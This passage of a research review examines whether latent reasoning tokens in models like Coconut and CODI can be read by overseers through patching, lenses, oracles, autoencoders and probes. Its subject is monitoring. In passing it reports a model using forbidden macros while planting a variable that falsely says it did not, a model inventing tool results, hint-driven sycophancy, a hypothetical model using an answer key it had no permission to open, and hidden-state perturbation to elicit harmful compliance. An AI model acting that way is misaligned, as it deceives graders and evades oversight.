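To test what the latent tokens could do without the question's numbers, the researchers blurred those numbers by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original latent tokens back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Tokens from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, but tokens with different results did not improve accuracy. The stored numbers clearly help cause the answer, but they are only part of what the model uses.

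*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) reports that a CODI model based on GPT-2 stores numbers at even-numbered latent steps and does calculations at odd-numbered ones. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the calculation steps.

Others have also seen an alternation, but they disagree about which tokens do what. *neverix's shortform* found readable results in the odd-numbered tokens and apparently random characters in the even-numbered ones. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* found the intermediate answers mostly in tokens 2 and 4, whereas Cywiński and colleagues' patches had their effect at tokens 3 and 5. Some of the disagreement may come from how the tokens are numbered. CODI produces a vector at the marker that opens the latent phase, and counting it as the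 first latent token shifts all the other numbers by one.

The alternation may also have little to do with CODI. Aswal and colleagues found a similar pattern in other GPT-2 models, including one that had only learned to write out its solutions. They didn't find it in their one-billion-parameter CODI model based on Llama, which is the same size as Cywiński and colleagues' model. A likely reason for the difference is that Cywiński and colleagues used problems with a fixed number of steps, while Aswal and colleagues used ordinary GSM8K problems, where averaging over solutions of different lengths could hide a regular pattern. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the third token of a new model holds the first result.

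Latent tokens may not work as a sequence of steps. Li and colleagues zeroed each token and measured how much this shifted the answer the model would give at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, each step mostly affected the next one. In latent models, the effect often skipped intermediate steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early token to the last one. An overseer who reads latent tokens in order, as if each followed from the one before, could therefore misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

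### Longer chains leave less to read

The team problem has two intermediate results. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested what happens when there are more. They trained CODI on a task where the model multiplies a running value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 7, 9 and 3, the running value starts at 7, becomes 14 (the remainder of 7 × 9 + 1 = 64) and ends at 43. This is a two-hop problem with one intermediate value, 14. Their model was tiny, with three layers and hidden states of 256 numbers.

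On two-hop problems, the intermediate value was readable in all six latent tokens. Liang and Pan swapped in hidden states from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate value. The model gave the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases when they made the swap at the opening marker, 80.1% at the first latent token and 71.5% at the second. At the fifth token it did so in only 0.5% of cases, so an overseer could read the intermediate value there even though changing it had almost no effect on the answer.

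A token can still be useful even if swapping it has no effect. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only the third token, and not the other latent tokens or the markers around them, the model kept 94% of its accuracy. Yet swapping the third token alone affected only about half the answers. Several tokens hold the value, so when a researcher changes one, the model can still get the original from another. Tests should change groups of tokens as well as single ones.

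On three-hop problems, both intermediate values became readable, though not in every training run. With four or more hops, usually only the last intermediate value was readable, or sometimes the last two, even at 31 hops, where there are 30 intermediate values. Using up to 20 latent tokens or up to seven layers did not reliably make the earlier values readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer depends on the early inputs. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 leaves only five possible results, so many different running values give the same result. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values like this because they share a factor with 50. After such a step, the model can still answer correctly even if it has lost much of the information about what came before.

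With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no input merges anything, and the model has to track the whole history. Across problems of up to 31 hops, CODI got 9% right with 41 and 44% with 50, while a model that wrote out its steps got 100% with both. With 41, even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Here, an unreadable latent token was a sign that the model had failed, not that the logit lens had missed successful reasoning.

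A monitor reading the latent tokens of a long chain would mostly see the end of the reasoning. Suppose a model takes a number from an answer key it had no permission to open, then converts it to the requested format over ten steps. The last latent tokens might show the correctly converted number but not its source, which the model no longer needs. A written chain would still show the model taking the number from the answer key, if the model had written that step down.

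This pattern may not hold for ordinary problems. Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse in GPT-2 on school mathematics, where their decoders reconstructed early steps better than late ones. Their task was different, since early numbers in a word problem often matter until the end, and so was their staged training, which starts with the early steps. Liang and Pan also found that the late values stayed readable when they removed CODI's alignment loss, but not when they also removed the loss for writing out solutions. The readable part of the trace may therefore depend on the model also learning to write its reasoning.

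### When changing the tokens makes no difference

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut's latent tokens are closer to placeholders than to reasoning. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters to use five latent tokens. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced each question's latent tokens with those from another question. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning between questions.

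| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after swap | Answers changed | Latent tokens: accuracy before and after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

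The researchers also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests by perturbing their hidden states. They trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then pushed the hidden states just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as harmless. Pushing the hidden states of the written reasoning worked on 50% of requests with Llama 3 and 58% with Llama 2, while pushing the latent tokens worked on 5% and 0%. With Qwen the gap was small, at 12% for the written reasoning and 10% for the latent tokens.

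The latent tokens had little influence in these tests, but the tests were poorly suited to detecting it. The models had been trained to use latent tokens on the ProntoQA logic puzzles, and that training did not teach them to use the tokens for general knowledge or for refusing harmful requests. A seven-billion-parameter model can often answer an MMLU question directly. The swapped written reasoning also supports an answer to a different question, in words the model has been trained extensively to follow, so it is bound to be more disruptive than five vectors.

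Aswal and colleagues found support for this reading when they removed the latent tokens, or the placeholders, from models trained separately on ProsQA logic puzzles and on arithmetic.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, tokens removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholders, GPT-2 | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
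| Coconut, Llama 1B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Placeholders, Llama 1B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |

The task explains most of the disagreement. As in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping tests, the models needed their latent tokens for arithmetic but not for ProsQA. However, the drop on arithmetic alone doesn't show that the tokens carry reasoning, because Llama also lost most of its accuracy without its placeholders. Patching gives better evidence. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem, inserted all the latent tokens from another and measured how far the output moved towards the second problem's answer. On arithmetic, patching had a strong effect in the GPT-2 versions of both Coconut and CODI. On Llama, it moved the output for CODI but hardly at all for Coconut, so the training method matters too.

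On ProsQA, patching the latent tokens had no effect, but Aswal and colleagues object to calling the tokens unused. They found the directions in each latent token to which the model's loss was most sensitive and amplified the vector along those directions by up to 100 times. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, strong amplification flipped ProsQA answers far more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent tokens is a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but an effect that appears only under heavy amplification shows that the tokens can change the answer, not that they normally do. The effect might still worry an overseer if someone could tamper with the hidden states.

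Zhang and colleagues also claim that Coconut encourages models to take shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and added a passage that hinted at the right answer. The model then scored nearly 100% when the hint was right, 13% when there was no hint and almost 0% when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. When trained without hints, it scored a little over 60% in all three cases.

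The model's reliance on hints may not come from the latent tokens. As evidence that it does, Zhang and colleagues report that errors caused by wrong hints rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, when the model still reasoned in writing, to almost 100% after the second, when latent tokens had been introduced. But by then the model had also seen every hint twice. A better control would have been a model that trained on the same data for just as long but kept reasoning in writing.

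None of these studies tests a model above four billion parameters on a task where the latent tokens clearly help. The evidence that latent tokens carry usable content comes from small models doing arithmetic, while some of the evidence that they carry little comes from larger models doing other tasks.

### Whether a latent token holds several solutions at once

Hao and colleagues cited the spread of probabilities over possible next steps on ProsQA as evidence that Coconut explores several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same spread, and the same narrowing at later steps, in the placeholder model, which has no latent tokens to feed back. The pattern therefore doesn't show that feeding hidden states back produces a parallel search.

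Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked at which categories the latent tokens favour. Suppose Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. A model is asked whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. If it searches in parallel, it should first give weight to both wug and zug, then settle on blicket. A GPT-2 Coconut model instead favoured the final answer from the start and kept repeating it. The model scored 99.0% with its latent tokens and 96.6% without them.

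Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle gave a very different result. In a two-layer model, the latent tokens gave most weight to the correct next category but kept substantial weight on the wrong ones. This model depended on its latent tokens, scoring 94.5% with them and 13.8% without them. With four layers the scores were 96.2% and 16.0%, and with eight they were 80.7% and 62.8%. A 12-layer model did no better with latent tokens than without them, at 61.6% and 63.0%.

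Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest two causes. A model with enough layers can find the answer while processing the question, so it has less need to search in its latent tokens. Ordinary language training also trains a model to settle on one next word. When they fed random blends of words into Qwen2-1.5B, the uncertainty collapsed in the last layers, but persisted in a copy with random weights. They saw a similar collapse with Soft Thinking's blended word vectors in the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model. Replacing a blend with its most likely word barely changed the hidden states, partly because most blends were already close to a single word.

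Li and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. They used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently across attempts, and measured how much support the less favoured answer kept at each latent step. When they scored the two answers in the model's normal answer format, one dominated from early on. When they read the latent tokens through a separate prompt, both answers kept considerable support until the last step. The tokens may contain an alternative that the model is no longer likely to choose, or the separate prompt may have added some of the uncertainty. Patching could help decide between these explanations, but it would have to show that the less favoured answer in a latent token can change the model's answer.

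A decoder could therefore list some of the options the two-layer model rejected, but in the GPT-2 model it would mostly find the answer the model was about to give.

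## Translating latent tokens back into steps

Patching can confirm that a model uses a number, but the researcher has to know which number to look for. An overseer usually starts with just a question, an answer and a few vectors. Verbalisation methods, which turn hidden states into text, are meant to work without that knowledge. The simplest is the logit lens, which decoded 24 and 28 from CODI's latent tokens in Walt's problem.

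### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To write a word, a model compares the hidden state h from its last layer with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. These vectors are the rows of a matrix W. The model normalises h, which puts its numbers on a standard scale, multiplies it by W to get a score for each word, and converts the scores into probabilities:

scores = W · norm(h)

P(word i) = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

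The logit lens applies the same calculation to a hidden state that the model does not turn into a word. Suppose the normalised state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words: "30" with the vector (1, 1), "40" with (1, 0) and "the" with (−1, 1). The scores are 3, 2 and −1, so the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%, and the lens lists "30" first.

Latent tokens in Coconut and CODI are last-layer states, so the lens shows which words the model would most likely have written at that point. The method needs no training, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that it only finds concepts that fit into a single vocabulary token. It can also miss information that doesn't correspond to any word. Researchers usually look at the ten most likely words. In three of the four arithmetic models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, those ten covered at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. In CODI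 on the one-billion-parameter Llama model, covering the same share took 5,000 words.

The logit lens works less well on earlier layers, which can store the same information in a different arrangement. The tuned lens adds a trained correction, called a translator, for each layer ℓ:

scores = W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those the model produces at its last layer. A tuned lens therefore estimates the last layer's output from an earlier layer.

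Informal tests on a one-billion-parameter CODI model show how much the readout depends on the translator's training. On the problem about the team that grows from 3 members to 24, the logit lens showed the intermediate results, 8 and 16. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text tokens also showed a 10 in the first, third and fifth latent tokens. The three numbers in the question add up to 10, though the tester took it for the final answer. Unless the model itself answered 10, this reading is weak evidence about its reasoning.

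Translators trained on CODI's latent tokens did worse than those trained on text. They tended to copy the last layer's readout and failed on activations from outside the latent phase. A translator trained on the odd-numbered latent tokens produced only numbers, even before latent reasoning began, while one trained on the even-numbered tokens produced far more words and line breaks. A number in a tuned lens's output may therefore come from the translator rather than the latent token.

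### Reading a solution from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which the plain logit lens works well. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model based on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, output 70. The table lists the numbers from the solution that appeared among the three closest words at each position, starting with the marker that opens the latent phase.

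| Position | Numbers from the solution | Rank among the closest words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10 | 2nd, 3rd |
| 1 | 30 | 1st |
| 2 | none | |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 2nd, 3rd |
| 4 | 40 | 1st |
| 5 | 30 | 2nd |
| 6 | 70 | 1st |

The inputs to each multiplication appear one position before the result, and 30 appears again just before the final sum. A reader could easily reconstruct the whole solution, but would have to supply the operators, which the lens rarely finds in any of these models. Here the numbers are enough, since 3 and 10 only make 30 by multiplication. If the numbers had been 2, 2 and 4, the reader couldn't have told whether the model had added or multiplied. The readout also doesn't show that the numbers refer to minutes, crosswords or sudokus.

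### Searching for a known solution

To find out how often this works, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches the readouts backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it starts with 70 and looks for 30 and 40 among the ten closest words at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. The program counts a solution only if it finds every step, and it ignores operators.

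They ran the search on 1,194 test problems from GSM8K-Aug. Most arithmetic problems have several valid solutions, so they added alternatives from another dataset, giving a median of five per problem. They also ran a version in which the numbers in the question could serve as inputs without appearing in the latent tokens. These are the results for problems the models answered correctly:

| What the program had to find | Coconut, GPT-2 | The other three models |
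|---|---|---|
| The original solution, with all its numbers | 54% | |
| Any valid solution, with all its numbers | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any valid solution, with the question's numbers allowed as inputs | 93% | 65–71% |

The other three, Coconut on Llama and CODI on both base models, mostly store results without the numbers that went into them, which is why the allowance matters so much. The allowance makes the search considerably easier. In a correctly answered two-step problem, the program only has to find one intermediate result, because the question supplies the remaining inputs.

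As a control, the researchers searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so ten words per position are too few to match just any solution. However, solutions to other problems mostly use unrelated numbers. A harder control would use wrong steps built from the right numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 for Carmen's problem. The control also can't establish whether latent reasoning produced the pattern, since Aswal and colleagues found matching intermediate results even in their model with fixed placeholders.

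Aswal and colleagues also tested the order of the steps in GPT-2 models, requiring the first latent token to match the first step, the second to match the second, and so on. Matches became much rarer at later steps in every model. Carmen's problem would also fail this test, because its results appear at positions 1, 4 and 6. The search is less strict, requiring only that inputs come before results, and that is probably the better standard for an overseer.

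Longer solutions are harder to recover. With the question's numbers allowed, the program found a valid solution in 99% of two-step problems for Coconut on GPT-2, but in only 38% of five-step problems. For CODI on GPT-2, the share fell from 85% to 20%. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer solution has more intermediate results to miss. If the program found each of CODI's intermediate results independently at the two-step rate of 85%, it would still recover 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the five-step solutions. It recovered only 20%, so each result must also be harder to find in longer solutions.

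Some of the failures come from the search. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution adds Bo's and Monic's crabs to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. Coconut's readout contained 36, 46 and 40 but no 76, which suggests that the model added all three numbers in one step. That is also correct, but it wasn't among the solutions the search checked for. In another problem, the model seemed to represent 30% as "30", while the search checked for 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on how much of the reasoning is readable.

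The results for wrong answers matter more to an overseer. The program found a valid solution behind 24% to 36% of them, again with the question's numbers allowed. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140. Its latent tokens contained 40 and then, very prominently, 140, while 60 appeared lower down at the answer position. A person reading the strongest words would see that the model had added the allowance instead of subtracting it, but a program that checked only for the correct solution would report that it was present.

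### Finding steps without a known solution

Real overseers rarely have a reference solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose a second method, forward chaining, for guessing the step behind each latent token and testing the guess by changing the question. In one of their examples, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the model has to find how many were given out. A CODI model based on Llama correctly answered 390.

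The method takes the highest-ranked whole number at each position and assumes it is the result of a step. At position 2 this was 17, so the method looked for ways to make 17 from two or three numbers, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The inputs could come from the question, from earlier results or from the words at a nearby earlier position. It found two candidates, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. To choose between them, it changed one number in the question at a time and ran the model again.

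| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | New number at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The readings fit 22 − 5 every time. The program tests a step at each position, then works backwards from the answer to assemble the full solution, which here is 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

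Dilgren and Wiegreffe run three tests on each step and report results for different pass marks. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the program found a complete solution in 93% of cases when each step had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% figure deserves little weight because the false candidate 5 + 22 − 10 also passed one of its tests. Requiring all three passes can reject correct steps, because a small model can follow the right step and still miscalculate after the program changes a number. For instance, when the program changed Izzy's 5 to a 6, the CODI model answered 400 instead of 380.

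The program verified solutions far less often when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. When the program can't verify a solution, that could therefore be a warning that the answer is unreliable, even if nobody knows the right one. A verified solution is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the tests show only that the number in a latent token depends on the question in the predicted way. Showing that the answer depends on the latent token requires an intervention such as patching.

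Moving from GPT-2 to the one-billion-parameter Llama model changed CODI's results by no more than 8 points, but Coconut's fell by up to 49. The most likely explanation is that the larger Coconut model makes little use of its latent tokens. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent token with its average over many problems, this model's accuracy on arithmetic fell by only 5.8 points, compared with 25 to 32 points for the others. If this explanation is right, the readout is poor because the latent tokens contain little reasoning, and a better lens wouldn't help much.

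Forward chaining also works only on problems that meet strict conditions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could use only 460 of the 1,319 test problems, because every number had to be different and fit into one vocabulary token. Each step has to follow from its inputs by one of a few known operations, and at least one input has to be traceable to the question. The method is also slow, with up to three extra runs for each candidate step, so it suits investigations and spot checks better than continuous monitoring.

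### Tools that translate activations into sentences

Other tools produce whole sentences. SIM-CoT's decoder can do this for latent tokens only because its training pairs each token with a written step. General tools are meant to work on any activation, but developers have built and tested them mainly on models that read and write ordinary text.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them for models including Qwen3-8B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The user takes some activations from the model under study and writes a prompt with one placeholder for each, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software rescales each activation v to the length of the oracle's own hidden state h at the placeholder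 and adds the two:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in words. Its training set contains about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's system prompt, classifies texts, or predicts the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. In every example, the developer can get the right answer from the text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in only 21% of cases, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals did so in 4%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models trained in this way, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks.

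Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The training loss is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

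L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. A description that captures more of the activation should give a lower loss. The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. After training, the NLAs for three Claude models accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

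These tools can find more than numbers. Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, but the model used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The NLA's text described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing of the kind. An overseer would want to recover this kind of information from a latent reasoner.

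The texts also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had been reading, where the truth is known, and found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. An overseer could also look for recurring claims in a latent reasoner, but there would be much less repetition across only six latent tokens.

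### Trying the general tools on latent reasoners

A latent reasoner is usually a retrained version of an ordinary model, so reusing a translator built for the original would be convenient. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model. But training a model to take its own hidden states as input is a larger change. It also creates positions where the input isn't a word, and a translator trained on ordinary text has no such positions in its training data.

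*Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal and undated write-up, describes an attempt to train an oracle directly on the latent tokens of a one-billion-parameter CODI model. The main difficulty was finding training questions with known answers, since nobody knows what a latent token means. The oracle instead learned to predict the final answer early, to predict how removing a step would affect the answer, and to reconstruct the question from the latent tokens and the answer. Its interpretations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle replied "72", the model's final answer. The author blames the training tasks, which all involved the final answer.

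A better oracle may still be possible despite this failure. The author's next ideas include reading intermediate layers and training a model to write text that ends in the same hidden state as a given latent token. The second idea resembles an NLA and needs no labelled examples.

The notes also give an argument for latent reasoning. Many models can control what they write in their CoT, and can even write it in capitals on request, but they may have less control over how a translator decodes their hidden states. A good translator could then be harder to deceive than a reader of written reasoning. This argument depends on a translator that nobody has yet built, and the author still leans towards thinking latent reasoning is worse for safety.

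A fluent translator can also make up the steps. If it can recover the question from the activations, it can solve the problem itself and present its own solution as the model's. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, showed signs of this. Given the activations from a maths problem, it wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. Tests of a translator on latent tokens should therefore include problems the model gets wrong, and compare the translator's output with what it writes when it is given only the question and answer.

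Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better translations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems immediately and checked whether the NLA's text mentioned a plausible method. The scores rose early in the NLA's training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Details of a calculation may contribute too little to the reconstruction to be worth including in the text.

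### Why recovered arithmetic says little about motives

Suppose a user adds "I think it's 27" to Walt's problem and the model answers 27. Forward chaining might detect the influence. If changing the remark to "I think it's 28" changed a latent token from 27 to 28, an overseer would know that the number came from the user. But the model might have taken the remark as evidence, or it might have known the right answer and agreed to please the user. An overseer would respond to these two cases very differently, but both would produce the same change from 27 to 28.

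Arithmetic is unusually easy to translate because the reader can fill in what the lens leaves out. A reader who sees 3, 10 and 30 can infer that the missing operator is multiplication, but "user", "27" and "agree" could come from many different sentences, so the reader can't infer the reason in the same way. A motive also has no fixed result that a program could predict and check after changing the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that forward chaining fails even on true-or-false puzzles, because many steps have the same result.

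The models' training also favours arithmetic, since Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions full of intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training may have produced the readable numbers. The logit lens may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning without such solutions. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which covers several kinds of task and models with up to eight billion parameters, is more optimistic and describes latent vectors as "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". But steering is easier than translation, because a researcher can find a direction that changes a model's behaviour without being able to say what a particular latent token represents.

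Tests on ordinary models give some idea of how hard it is to recover a model's motives. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's text and decided whether the mark had misled the model. The researchers determined the correct verdict by removing the mark and checking whether the model's answer changed. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training iterations, and none of the changes that made the NLA better at most other tasks helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

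The same NLAs could sometimes reveal a judgement the model had not written down. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. The NLA sometimes described the invented passages as "mock license records" or "fake wallet audit results". The researchers read these activations while the model was writing out the invention, which took many tokens. A latent reasoner might make the same decision within a few latent tokens and write only the result.

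## Probing for behaviour that the text would have shown

A probe gives one score for one behaviour chosen in advance, which is easier than translating the contents of a latent token into words. If an overseer only wants to know whether a model copied the user's answer, a reliable copying detector would be enough, even if nobody could say what the latent tokens meant.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this on four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in latent tokens, using CODI and SIM-CoT. For each version, the researchers measured how well several monitors could detect when a hint had changed the model's answer.

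### Deciding when a hint changed the answer

Suppose the user in Walt's problem adds, "I think the answer is 13 but I'm curious to hear what you think." The right answer is 13. If the model prints 13, it may have worked the answer out or copied it, and the output looks the same either way. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ran every problem twice, with and without the hint, and gave each pair of runs a label:

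Y = 1 if the answer with the hint matches the hint and the answer without it does not; otherwise Y = 0

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 13 | 1, the hint changed the answer |
| 13 | 13 | 0, the model agreed with the hint anyway |
| 28 | 28 | 0, the model ignored the hint |

The monitors get only the run with the hint, as they would in normal use. They have to predict the label without access to the answer the model would have given if there were no hint.

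Ferreira and colleagues used only correct hints in the test because a wrong hint would make the task trivial. Without a hint, the CODI and SIM-CoT models give a randomly chosen wrong answer less than 1% of the time in arithmetic, so a model that prints the wrong answer from the hint has almost certainly followed it. Anyone could detect this by comparing the answer with the hint.

Correct hints have a different drawback. If the model nearly always adopts the hint, the label is 1 when the model would have got the problem wrong by itself and 0 when it would have got it right. A monitor could then score well by recognising hard problems, without detecting how the model used the hint. It would miss a model that could easily have solved the problem but agreed with a wrong suggestion to please the user. Running the finished monitors on wrong hints, including wrong hints on easy problems, would show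 how much of their success comes from recognising difficulty.

The original models were also unsuitable for the test because a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%, and SIM-CoT's from 56.1% to 29.5%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions further on a mixture of problems with and without hints. Afterwards, CODI scored 54.4% without a hint and 94.5% with one. They trained each version three times and saved copies along the way to test models that relied on hints to different degrees. They acknowledge that they induced this behaviour and did not find it occurring naturally.

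### What each monitor could read

| Monitor | What it reads | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer equals the hint | All four versions |
| Prompted reader | The question, hint, written steps and answer | The version that writes its steps |
| Fine-tuned reader | The hinted question and the answer, plus any written or decoded steps | All four versions |
| Probe | Hidden states at the answer's tokens | All four versions |

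The prompted reader is Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to look for reasoning that doesn't justify the answer. The fine-tuned reader is a language model trained on the labels. For the latent versions, one form of the fine-tuned reader sees only the question and answer. Other forms also see either the ten words closest to each latent token under the logit lens or, for SIM-CoT, the text from its decoder.

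The probe also learns from the labels. It reads the hidden states from six of the Llama model's 16 layers. At layer ℓ, it gives the hidden state aᵢ of each answer token an attention score and a value score, using two learned vectors, then averages the value scores with weights that depend on the attention scores:

wᵢ = exp(q · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · aⱼ)

sₗ = Σᵢ wᵢ (v · aᵢ)

A final weighted sum combines the six layer scores into one. The "answer's tokens" include the fixed words "The answer is", but the probe's weight falls mostly on the number or letter that follows. The main probe doesn't take the latent tokens as input, although the answer's hidden states may contain information from them.

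### Results on familiar kinds of question

The monitors were trained on GSM8K-style arithmetic problems and ECQA common-sense multiple-choice questions. The table gives their average AUROC on new examples from the same two sets. Each figure is the score on unfamiliar questions plus the published drop in AUROC on those questions, so rounding may shift it by 0.01.

| Version | Arithmetic: reader | Arithmetic: reader with logit lens | Arithmetic: probe | Questions: reader | Questions: reader with logit lens | Questions: probe |
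|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 0.87 | | 0.91 | 0.71 | | 0.94 |
| Written | 0.92 | | 0.91 | 0.68 | | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The probe scores highest in six of the eight combinations of version and task. The exceptions are arithmetic with written steps, where the fine-tuned reader is ahead by 0.01, and common-sense questions with SIM-CoT, where the reader given the decoder's text scores 0.80.

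In arithmetic, a monitor that can read the hidden states loses almost nothing when the written steps are removed. The loss is larger for a monitor that sees only text, whose score falls from 0.92 with the written steps to 0.81 with just the question and answer. That is still high for a monitor with no access to any reasoning, perhaps because it has learned which problems a small model tends to get wrong.

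The written steps help in arithmetic because they often contradict the answer. In one example, the model wrote "20 − 4 = 16, 16/20 × 100 = 80" and then answered 60, which was the hint. The final answer differed from the last calculated result in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of the others. A simple program that checked for this mismatch would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.79 − 0.04) / 2, or about 0.88, the same as the 14-billion-parameter prompted reader.

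Contradictions were much rarer in the common-sense questions. Here Ferreira and colleagues counted a mismatch when the written reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. In one case, the model wrote that a comforter keeps people warm in bed and belongs in a bedroom, then chose "living room". Mismatches occurred in 26% of the hint-driven cases and 7% of the others, so a detector based on them alone would have an AUROC of about 0.60. An open question usually allows a plausible argument for several options, so the model can support the hinted one without contradicting itself.

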